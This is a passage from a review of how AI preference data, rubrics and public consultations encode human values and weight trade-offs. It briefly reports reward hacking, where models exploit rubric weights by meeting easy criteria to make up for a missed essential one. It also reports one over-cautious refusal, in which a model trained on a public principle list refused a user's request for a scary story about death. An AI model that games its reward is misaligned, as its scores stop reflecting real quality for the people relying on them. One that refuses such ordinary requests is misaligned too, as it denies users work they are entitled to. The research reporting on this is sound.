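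The extra protection for safety therefore reflects the priorities of whoever set the limits more than those of the participants. It could still be justified, since an unsafe answer can hurt people outside the conversation. In most comparisons, the weight on safety also could not affect the result. Petrova and colleagues report that participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time, compared with 10% for the overall winner.

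### Who sets the weights in practice

Developers who state priorities can change them between training and evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports that annotators put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in final evaluations. An annotator could follow both sets of instructions correctly and give the same pair of responses opposite labels. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no stated order of priorities for GPT-4 or OpenAI's follow-up work.

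Weights can also come from engineering tests. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, gives each dimension a weight from 0 to 3. The researchers chose these weights using an ablation study, which compares results with parts of a system changed or removed, so the balance between safety and usefulness depends partly on which tests they used.

Long written guidelines leave trade-offs open as well. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants to tell a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Claude models tended to favor ethical responsibility, Gemini models to favor emotional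 depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok to favor efficiency.

Some of this divergence reflects the companies' different aims. But three LLM judges who had the full text of OpenAI's guidelines reached only moderate agreement on whether responses complied with them (a kappa of 0.42), often because they interpreted the principles differently.

### Withholding verdicts when training needs a number

Pan and colleagues recommend checking separately whether the rubric supports the verdict, what premise someone added if it doesn't, and whether the result matches the person it is meant to represent. If the rubric doesn't support the verdict and no one has added a premise, they would withhold it. Withholding a verdict works well in testing, where it is useful to know that the rubric doesn't determine one. It is harder in training because most methods still need a winner or a score.

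Dropping the undecided pairs would remove the evidence of how people make trade-offs. In HUMAINE, participants had a clear overall preference in 26,843 comparisons, and the dominance rule leaves 4,406 of them (16%) undecided. A model trained only on the rest would learn to prefer responses that are better in every way, a preference few people dispute. Recording the undecided pairs as ties wouldn't help, because the model would be trained as if people didn't care which response they got.

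Declaring the weights is more practical and still produces a single number, but the weights can have effects their labels don't suggest. *Rubrics as Rewards* assigns 1.0 to "essential" criteria and 0.7 to "important" ones, so a response that meets two important criteria outscores one that meets only the essential criterion, by 1.4 to 1.0. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that models can learn to exploit this and compensate for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones.

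*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) prevents this with an explicit priority rule. A response gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Otherwise, its reward is the usual weighted sum. The reward is still a single number, and a response that narrowly fails one essential criterion gets the same zero reward as one that fails them all.

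Even declared weights may not have the intended effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly separate good responses from bad ones on every criterion but score them further apart on some criteria than on others. Suppose a judge's scores for accurate and inaccurate responses differ by 0.8, while its scores for warm and cold ones differ by 0.2. With equal weights, accuracy has four times as much influence as warmth.

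Developers may also prefer not to declare weights for a practical reason. In the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments, training worked best overall when the judge saw the whole rubric and chose a single score itself. The researchers found fixed weights easier to interpret but hard to tune and sometimes brittle. They tried only one set of hand-picked weights, so others might have done better. But a single score doesn't show how the judge traded off the criteria.

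Declaring a trade-off lets people dispute the weights, just as publishing a list of dimensions lets them dispute the list, although Pan and colleagues acknowledge that declaring a trade-off doesn't make it legitimate. If a developer publishes the criterion scores and weights with the final reward, someone who prefers one short travel recommendation can apply their own weights and see B win. From the final scores of 0.70 and 0.30 alone, they couldn't tell that the result depended on the weights.

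## Finding dimensions in existing feedback by machine

People can dispute a published list of dimensions, but someone has to write it first. Several research teams have tried to do without a list by using software to find the qualities that distinguish the responses annotators have already chosen from the ones they rejected. In principle, this could reveal dimensions that no designer had thought of.

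### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, begin by separating what a dataset could measure from what its annotators preferred. They write the probability of a particular prompt p, pair of responses A and B, and choice y as a product of three parts:

Pr(p) × Pr(A, B | p) × Pr(y | A, B, p)

A preference dataset depends on who writes the prompts, how the developer generates the responses, and who annotates them. When two responses differ in some feature, a choice between them could reveal a preference about it, so that feature is a measurable preference. A feature that predicts which response annotators choose is an expressed preference. Measurable preferences can be found without annotations, so researchers can check what a dataset can measure before they pay anyone to annotate it.

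If only one of two responses consoling a grieving user mentions God, religious content is measurable because the responses differ on it. It is also expressed in the feedback if 60% of annotators choose the response that mentions God, but not if they split evenly.

### From text to named features

The method has three steps. In the first, an embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting B's list from A's shows how the two responses differ, but readers can't interpret the resulting numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild each list of differences from 32 features. On average, only about four features are active for any pair, which encourages each one to represent a single recognisable difference. A positive value means that A has more of that quality, and a negative value means that B does. This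 first step does not use the annotators' choices.

In the second step, GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values on a feature and briefly describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's values more than chance would explain.

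The third step estimates how each feature relates to the choices:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit just because it is common in longer responses. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is easier to read.

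### How much the features capture

To test the features, Movva and colleagues used them to predict annotators' choices and measured success by AUC. AUC is the probability that the model rates A's chances higher in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

Averaged over five datasets, the features reached 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. They captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The share was 93% on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Much of the loss on HH-RLHF came from the embeddings, which reached 0.647 before the autoencoder compressed them, compared with 0.789 for the reward model. The features could easily miss a value that affects few choices.

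The researchers also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment annotators had written for their choices. An LLM judge found that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the features active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features often describe things people had in mind. But the judge ignored whether annotators liked or disliked a feature, so praise for bullet points and complaints about them would both count as matches.

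### Seven datasets compared

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table shows a few of the features that predicted choices and their effects on win rate in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
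| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Suggests actions over abstract advice on mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values, but the two datasets measure different things. PRISM's features mostly concern whether a response engages with the prompt. For a prompt about abortion or religion, one response might give substantive information while the other declines to answer. Community Alignment's features are more about content, such as whether a response brings up social justice or takes an optimistic view.

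The researchers think this difference arises because PRISM sampled responses independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment used negatively correlated sampling from one. This may also explain why the original PRISM responses helped so little in the earlier attempts to teach models traditional or secular values, since a choice between an answer and a refusal is weak evidence of whether someone favours tradition.

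Some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often merge datasets for training, so opposing preferences could cancel out.

The sustainability result shows why a feature's name needs checking against the data. Responses that emphasised sustainability did far worse in Community Alignment, although 75% of its annotators described their politics as centre or left. In each example, the user asked for something else, such as formal outfits or help building a website, and one response discussed thrift shopping or web hosts that use renewable energy. Annotators probably rejected these responses because they were irrelevant. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in general, even when a user cares about it.

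Developers can also act on a named feature. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which users had most clearly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on a safety test, where guessing would score 25%. A model trained after the reversal scored 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. Reversing the labels overrules the people who voted, which may be justified for dangerous requests, and the named feature shows which of their preferences the developer overruled.

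Community Alignment records who made each choice, so the researchers could also estimate how much a feature's effect varied between annotators. Formatting was by far the most divisive feature. Annotators generally preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Among features closer to values, the effect of "cultural or spiritual reflections" differed by political leaning, and the effect of "traditional, cautious, authority-respecting choices" differed by country. Adjusting the formatting feature to each annotator improved predictions by only about 1%. Eldagla and colleagues had found no measurable gain from personal scores on the same dataset, so any individual differences these methods can detect seem to be small.

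### Inverse Constitutional AI

Another way to find dimensions is to ask a language model to propose them. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. Given a set of choices, they look for the constitution of at most n principles that best allows a language model to reproduce them. Their algorithm has five steps:

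1. A language model reads each pair and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An embedding model and a clustering algorithm group similar principles.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, picking a response or marking the principle as irrelevant.
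5. The algorithm ranks principles by correct minus incorrect predictions and keeps the top n. By default, it discards any that are relevant to less than 10% of pairs.

The method can recover preferences that go against the model's own. Findeis and colleagues reversed every choice in a set of human preferences, and GPT-4o's default judgments matched only 27% of the reversed choices. When GPT-4o was given a constitution derived from 65 of the reversed pairs, its judgments matched 66% of the choices in unseen pairs.

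But the fifth step puts rare or contested values at a disadvantage. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and in 80 of them one response is religious and the other secular. A principle about religion applies to only 8% of pairs, so the algorithm discards it even if every annotator chose the same way. If there are instead 200 such pairs and annotators choose the religious response 60% of the time, the principle is right on 120 pairs and wrong on 80, for a score of +40. A formatting principle that is right on 400 pairs and wrong on 300 scores +100 and ranks higher. If annotators split evenly over religion, the principle about religion scores zero.

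The choices may also fit several explanations. Findeis and colleagues studied a group of PRISM participants, all born in one region, who had rated the model Mistral-7B unusually highly. They derived constitutions from 30 pairs in which members of the group had preferred Mistral-7B's response, and these constitutions favoured concise answers. But any trait that set Mistral-7B apart from the other models would have predicted these choices, so participants may have liked its brevity or something else about it. The researchers acknowledge that different constitutions can explain the same data equally well and that none proves what annotators were thinking.

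### A flurk in the glooben

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of this problem from HelpSteer2. A user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The first response apologised for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asked for the question again in English. The second, longer response said it didn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asked for more context.

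The annotator preferred the second response, writing that the first was "a little snarky" and that asking for English seemed dismissive. The preference was about respect, but a model given only the choice, without the explanation, might produce a principle favouring detailed answers.

The Grounded Constitutional AI method draws its principles from two kinds of text that people wrote themselves. A language model produces "contextual principles" by turning HelpSteer2 annotators' reasons into general rules. It produces "general principles" from PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave, which they wrote before using the models. Software then clusters similar principles, and a language model summarises the most central ones in each cluster.

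The final selection works differently for the two kinds. A contextual principle's score is

correct predictions / (relevant pairs + 9)

The extra 9 lowers the scores of rare principles most. A principle that correctly predicts all nine of its relevant pairs scores 0.50, while one that correctly predicts 700 of 1,000 scores 0.69. General principles have no choices to predict, so the method ranks their clusters by how similar their statements are. This only roughly measures consensus, because a few people using similar words can form a tighter cluster than many people who express a shared concern differently.

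The language model can also omit values that people state. One PRISM participant asked for AI to be friendly, avoid unethical responses, remember past conversations and "always be respectful". The paper lists the three principles that the model extracted from this statement, and respect isn't among them.

### Reasons for choices and statements of values

To compare the two sources, Bell and colleagues counted how often each text contained at least one keyword related to a theme.

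| Theme | HelpSteer2 reasons | PRISM statements |
|---|---|---|
| Directness | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Ethics | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Factuality | 25.1% | 33.1% |
| Safety | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Fairness | 0.7% | 11.5% |
| Tone | 3.6% | 25.5% |

Fairness appeared about 16 times as often in the PRISM statements. Bell and colleagues suggest that people seldom mention a concern while comparing responses if the models already handle it well or if it rarely comes up. A method that learns only from such comparisons will then underestimate how much people care about it.

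The instructions probably account for some of the gap, because HelpSteer2 annotators worked from a ranked list of priorities, while PRISM participants described the principles they wanted in their own words. The two groups were also made up of different people. The table is therefore strong evidence that the two kinds of question produce different lists of values, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from seeing the responses.

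The researchers built a ten-principle constitution with each method and showed both to 51 people. For personal use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 preferred the one from Inverse Constitutional AI. For governing AI across the United States, the split was 40 to 10, with one tie, and on moral grounding it was 43 to 2, with six ties.

Another 50 people rated principles one at a time, without seeing either full list. Their ratings of agreement and of suitability for the country did not differ significantly between the two lists. Of seven other qualities, only fairness differed significantly, with the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI rated slightly higher (4.33 against 4.08 out of 5).

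Bell and colleagues conclude that the combination of principles matters, and the two lists suggest why. Nearly all the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI concern clear, detailed or relevant answers. Each is easy to agree with, but together they leave out harm, bias and factual accuracy, which the grounded list covers. People could notice these gaps only when they saw the whole list. Aich and colleagues' simulated experts also had difficulty noticing gaps when they voted on criteria one by one.

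The survey doesn't show whether written reasons improved the constitution. Half of the grounded principles came from the PRISM statements, which Inverse Constitutional AI didn't use, and these may account for most of the constitution's advantage. A constitution built only from annotators' reasons would have helped separate the effect of the reasons from that of the statements. Bell and colleagues stress that their method produces candidates, which the people affected should discuss and approve before anyone trains a model on them.

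### Rubrics learned from preferences

*PReMISE* applies a similar process to rubrics. A language model reads each pair of responses, lists 5 to 15 criteria on which they differ, and scores both responses on each. On UltraFeedback, this produced 3,151 candidate criteria. Repeated clustering and merging reduced these to 711, and the method then selected 20 that had many sources and differed from one another.

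The rule for merging helps prevent conflation. The language model may combine two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. In the bonus example, an equal split scores high on equality and low on rewarding contribution, so the rule would keep these criteria separate.

To count a rubric's independent directions, *PReMISE* calculates the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the criterion scores, which show how much the scores vary in each direction. If p_i is direction i's share of the total variation, the effective dimensionality is

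exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Two uncorrelated criteria with equal variation have an effective dimensionality of 2. If their correlation is 0.943, as between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, two uncorrelated components account for about 97% and 3% of the variation, and the effective dimensionality falls to 1.14. On UltraFeedback, the 20 criteria from *PReMISE* had an effective dimensionality of 15, compared with 10 for Auto-Rubric and 4 for the four criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI. Random scoring errors can also raise this number. UltraFeedback's preferences came from GPT-4, so these results are weak evidence about the range of human values.

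Some criteria separate responses well but don't predict which one people prefer. Length differs in many pairs, for example, but the longer response may be preferred only about half the time. *PReMISE* includes an optional step that drops criteria on which the preferred response doesn't score higher often enough. This raised LLM judges' average accuracy at predicting choices from 65.0% to 68.6%, but reduced effective dimensionality from 15 to 11. Dropping weak predictors makes sense if the aim is to predict the average choice, but it could remove a criterion such as equality if half the annotators strongly want equal shares and the other half strongly oppose them.

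Very different rubrics predict people's choices about equally well. Inverse Constitutional AI averaged about three criteria per dataset and reached 67.5% accuracy, while AutoRule averaged 26 and reached 68.2%. AgentEval, which writes its criteria from a description of the task and uses no preference data, also reached 68.2%. A judge may rely largely on its own standard for a good response, whatever the rubric contains, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that a rubric contains the reasons for people's choices.

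### Adding criteria during training

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) looks for missing criteria while a model is training. In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One response usefully adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while another includes an unnecessary detail about acidic conditions. Both get full marks because the rubric doesn't cover either addition.

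OnlineRubrics compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt. One response in each pair comes from the current model and the other from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini identifies differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into criteria and assigns weights. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric before the next training update.

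Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a mathematical bound. They assume the true reward is a weighted sum of the rubric's criteria and some missing ones. The error in a training update is then at most a constant times the total absolute weight of the missing criteria. If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, adding the first reduces the total from 5 to 2. This reduction holds only if the new criterion belongs in the true reward and has the right weight. The bound also assumes that a single true reward exists, which isn't the case when people want opposite things.

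The method raised a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, from 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone to 55.0%. The length-corrected win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers may explain much of the gain. Scores also improved on science questions and other tests, usually by a few points.

The new criteria often concerned evidence, practicality, organisation and handling of uncertainty. This isn't surprising, because the prompts were general requests and science problems, and o3-mini's instructions were to separate "genuinely helpful responses from those gaming the system". No person chose between the responses, so o3-mini's output determined both which differences mattered and which side was better.

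### Dimensions without names

A method can also learn dimensions without describing them in words. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen response's embedding in each of 550,000 preference pairs. It then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most, the next most variable direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction gives every response a score, so it can serve as a small reward model.

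The directions come from the average of zzᵀ, a table of the products of every pair of numbers in z. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes z to −z but leaves these products the same. So, apart from an adjustment that centres the data on zero, the directions depend on how responses differ, not on which ones people chose. They are closer to measurable preferences than to expressed ones. The method takes account of a new user's preferences later, by giving more weight to directions that fit a small sample of that user's choices.

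On a test with pairs labelled for qualities such as humour and scientific rigour, a single reward score from a small model was right 71.4% of the time. Combining 100 of the learned directions, using five example choices for each quality, raised this to 90.0%. Random directions reached 84.8%, so much of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. The learned directions had a clearer advantage with a larger model, where they reached 93.1%, compared with 87.5% for the best random directions and 84.4% for the single score.

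A language model can't mislabel unnamed directions, and they could capture qualities that are hard to put into words, but a single direction can still combine several qualities. In the smaller model, one direction best predicted humour and tied for best at predicting user-friendliness. Luo and colleagues did not examine each direction, and they warn that some could reflect harmful preferences. A developer who knows that a feature is about bullet points can safely adapt it to each user, as Movva and colleagues did, while leaving political features alone. The developer wouldn't know what they were adapting if they used an unnamed direction, such as direction 9 of 2,048.

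### Who supplies the names

None of these methods can find a value that is absent from the prompts, the responses and anything people wrote about them. Grounded Constitutional AI partly addresses this by including statements people made before seeing any responses, but those statements are limited to what occurred to people when they were asked.

A language model also chooses the words for most of the dimensions. Movva and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to describe features concisely and in terms of concrete attributes. They gave it three examples, including ones about discussing sustainability and fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing. Two of the study's most prominent findings also concern sustainability and refusals. Examples in the data support both findings, but the instructions may have made GPT-5 more likely to describe features in those terms.

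The check on the descriptions catches plainly wrong ones but can let imprecise ones through. With 300 test pairs and a correction for 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of about 0.18, which would account for only about 3% of the variation in the feature. Many descriptions fit much better. Movva and colleagues recommend reading example pairs before relying on any of them.

Even an accurate name for a feature can cover several values. The Community Alignment feature contrasts "cultural or spiritual reflections" with "concrete, practical details". The two consolations for the grieving user give the same practical details, and both offer a reflection on death. The feature could therefore score them almost equally, although only one invokes God. A researcher could relabel the pairs to separate faith from culture, but would first have to suspect that the difference matters.

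## Asking people to write the criteria

Software can only estimate people's reasons from their past choices. Asking people what a good response should do is more direct. OpenAI tried this in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a public dataset of criteria for judging responses to contested prompts.

About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each saw up to 20 prompts, such as a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that a response should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should not, and the size of the number showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these, so each has only one rating.

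OpenAI then used language models to remove criteria that were off-topic, unclear or hard to apply, such as "+1" or "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt. If all six ready-made criteria were kept, participants wrote about nine of the 15 criteria for an average prompt.

The dataset comes in two versions. The full version keeps all the remaining criteria, even when they contradict each other. For the core version, language models and human reviewers rewrote the criteria so that each described something desirable and merged those that repeated an idea. They then kept up to four per prompt, choosing the ones with the highest average ratings that were compatible with one another.

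### Thirteen criteria become four

One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny (the marriage of one man to several women) in rural Senegal. Its full list has 13 criteria and its core list has four. The table matches the criteria in the two lists by content.

| Core criterion | Matching criteria in the full list |
|---|---|
| Keep a culturally sensitive, neutral tone | Three about tone and judgment |
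| Give factual, cited economic advantages in rural Senegal | Four about evidence and keeping to Senegal |
| Mention how polygyny affects gender equality | Assess benefits and harms for women; point out patriarchal power and drawbacks for women |
| Use simple analogies or metaphors | One, almost unchanged |
| None | Include Islamic context; avoid moral or religious commentary; explain local reasons for gender roles |

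One criterion asked for Islamic context, and another asked for no religious commentary unless the user requested it. A list of compatible criteria could keep only one of them, but the core version omits religion entirely, even though people on both sides had written down or rated what they wanted. It would therefore give the same score to two responses that differ only in whether they explain the role of Islam.

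The criterion on gender equality conflates opposing arguments. A response could meet it by arguing that polygyny gives women economic security or that it leaves them under their husbands' control. The full list at least specified both benefits and harms. A stylistic preference for analogies took one of the four places.

### From ratings to a score

To score a response on the full list, Hitzig and colleagues add up the contributions of the criteria it meets, then divide by the highest total that a response could achieve. Criterion k contributes

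m_k × n_k^(1/4)

where m_k is its average rating and n_k is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more ratings, but the effect is small, because 16 raters count only twice as much as one. An average of +6 from 16 people contributes 6 × 2 = 12, while one participant's +10 for their own criterion contributes 10. On the core list, the score is simply the share of criteria that the response meets.

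Averaging makes contested values look unimportant. Suppose 16 people rate the criterion "offers religious comfort" for the grieving user in the earlier example. Ten give it +8 and six give it −8, so the average is +2. If all 16 give +5 to "includes contact details for a bereavement service", religious comfort counts for less than half as much in the score, although everyone felt more strongly about it.

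The full dataset includes the ratings behind these averages, so other researchers can calculate scores differently. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that any single score involves a compromise when people disagree, and suggest reporting results for different weightings or groups of people.

### Predicting what the crowd prefers

To check the scores, OpenAI ran a second study with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the first. For 140 of the prompts, participants ranked three responses: the original participants' favourite, a rewrite that incorporated up to three of the crowd's criteria, and a rewrite that aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity.

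When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues also averaged everyone's rankings into one crowd ranking per prompt. The full scores matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs and the core scores for 76%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The first figure is lower partly because people disagree. If 62 of every 100 people prefer the same response in each pair, a score that always matches the majority's preference will predict only 62% of individual choices. The scores do contain information about what this crowd liked.

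These results are much weaker evidence that the criteria cover people's values. The core list had about 11 fewer criteria per prompt, yet it predicted choices as well as the full list, and the two put about 90% of pairs in the same order. The missing criteria may have mattered little to participants, or participants may have wanted opposite things, which cancel out in a crowd ranking. The study can't separate these explanations. All three responses were versions of a single text, so they may not have differed on any contested value. If the original had no Islamic context, for example, a rewrite for clarity would probably have none either.

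The first study was a harder test because OpenAI had generated its four responses from different opinions about the ideal answer. The full scores matched the crowd's order for only 61% of pairs and the core scores for 58%, even though the same participants had supplied the criteria after reading the responses. The responses also varied more in score, which should have made them easier to rank. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare because they used different responses, but the first study's lower figures are more relevant to disagreements about values.

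### What OpenAI did with the public's views

OpenAI had already used the first study to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt but did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that a reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

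Many of the Spec's principles are open to interpretation, and the model that applied them had been trained on data about human preferences. Some of the 80% agreement may have come from that training, so it is not quite the same as 80% public support for the Spec.

The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and explanations and drafted changes by hand. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this.

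OpenAI's staff then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others to later work, and rejected others because of principle or feasibility. They were less likely to adopt proposals that affected the rules with the highest authority, which users and developers can't override. They also considered safety policy, planned product changes, and risks they could not detect from the study, such as the possibility that looser rules would allow large-scale political manipulation.

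There is a reasonable case for this kind of review, because someone who judges a single persuasive message cannot see what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. But OpenAI decided what to conclude from the public's input without showing participants the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant.

### Four projects that started earlier

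In CoVal, OpenAI chose the prompts, the responses and six criteria before anyone took part. Other researchers have involved people earlier. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), members of the public proposed and voted on principles for training an Anthropic model. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, based rules on discussions with members of historically marginalised groups. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) used a chatbot to interview people about their values. In *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), participants named the dimensions themselves.

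| Project | Participants | What they contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Statements about how AI should behave, and votes | 75 principles |
| Bergman and colleagues | 44 people from four US groups | Comments on sample conversations | 38 rules |
| Klingefjord and colleagues | 500 US adults | Interviews, and votes on which values are wiser | 85 values, 100 links between them |
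| Soni and colleagues | 11 US students, 15 professionals from India | Labels for responses, and a group discussion | 6 dimensions from one group, 11 from the other |

### Statements and votes

Huang and colleagues used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants had to cast at least 30 votes before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

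Polis divided participants into two groups based on how they voted. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated levels of agreement in the two groups:

P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% agreement in each group if both support a statement equally. A statement about offering mourners religious comfort would score only 0.36 if 60% of each group agreed. The researchers chose the cut-off to give the public's list 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own list, rather than because they considered 85% a fair level of support. They thought matching the number would make training more likely to work.

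Three researchers merged similar statements by hand, and the team reworded the results as instructions for comparing responses, which could change their effect. One principle is to choose the "least scary" response, and a model trained on the list refused a user's request for a very scary story about death. The person who suggested that AI should not be scary may have meant something quite different.

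About half of the concepts on the public's list also appeared on Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Anthropic's list, however, included four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. The public's list had none, although one of the 21 initial statements was about respecting non-Western perspectives. Consulting the public can therefore remove a value as well as add one, especially when all the participants live in one country.

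Two other initial statements contradicted each other, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Neither had enough support across both groups. The final list mentions both the common good and human autonomy but prioritizes neither. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, so this public list has the same problem as the unweighted rubrics discussed earlier.

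### Rules and dimensions from discussion

Bergman and colleagues held eight 90-minute online discussions, two with each of four groups: women, Latina/o/x people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on hateful speech suggested themes for each group, a language model generated conversations about those themes, and the researchers picked ambiguous ones. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were and then discussed them. In each group's first session, participants could also suggest missing themes for the second.

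Two of the researchers wrote the rules from their notes and transcripts, and participants did not write any themselves. A comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule that a chatbot should not be rude or judgmental towards the user. The researchers combined similar rules from different groups, and outside experts checked whether the wording was faithful to the comments.

The rules put more emphasis on impartiality than developers' lists did. When the researchers sorted the rules into categories, impartiality accounted for 21% of them but did not appear in the lists for Claude and Meta's Llama 2. Preventing harm accounted for 11%, compared with 30% for Claude and 73% for Llama 2. Participants also wanted chatbots to show more humility. In one sample conversation, a chatbot tells a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry mean they no longer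 count as underprivileged. A participant said the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't make that judgment.

Some of the differences probably come from the conversations the groups discussed. Claude's list had principles about AI seeking power or threatening humanity, while these participants saw conversations about identity and stereotypes. They had little reason to mention extinction, whatever they thought about it.

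Soni and colleagues gave participants more control. Each person chatted freely with a history tutor for high-school students, then labelled its answers with whatever values they noticed. The labels for one answer about Thanksgiving ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased" and "American viewpoint". Each group then met to agree on a set of dimensions and define them.

Both groups used the word "bias", but the US students were mainly concerned with race and cultural framing, while the Indian professionals emphasised religion and colonial rule. Merging the labels by name would have conflated these concerns. The Indian group also created a dimension for the school of thought behind an answer, so that teachers could show students several interpretations of the same facts. None of the major preference datasets has anything similar. Other dimensions were more familiar. For example, both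 groups wanted to rate the complexity of answers, as HelpSteer does.

These dimensions do not represent the views of Americans or Indians, because the groups were small and mostly male, and technical problems cut into the Indian group's discussion time. The pilot shows only that people can do the task and that they produce some dimensions that developers have not produced.

Samiksha, a test of health chatbots described in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), bases its evaluation categories on data from community members and the views of medical and other experts. This approach could help with matters that HealthBench leaves to physicians, such as how to give patients bad news.

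### Interviews about values

Klingefjord and colleagues objected that people can vote for a statement on Polis without sharing any particular value. They cited the principle of choosing the response with "the most good qualities", which is hard to oppose but gives a model almost no guidance. According to OpenAI's public talk *Collective Alignment* (2024), their project was one of ten that OpenAI funded from nearly 1,000 applications to test democratic methods of governing AI.

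Participants chose one of three situations in which a user asks a chatbot for help. The user is a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, or someone who wants to know about the weapons carried by the rioters at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone answered with a slogan, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to when making them.

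The result was a "values card", a short list of things that a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice and considers part of living well. This format can separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards that could all count as honesty. One is about matching claims to the strength of the evidence, another about speaking carefully so that others won't misunderstand, and the third about staying true to oneself. A rubric with a single honesty dimension would treat them as the same value.

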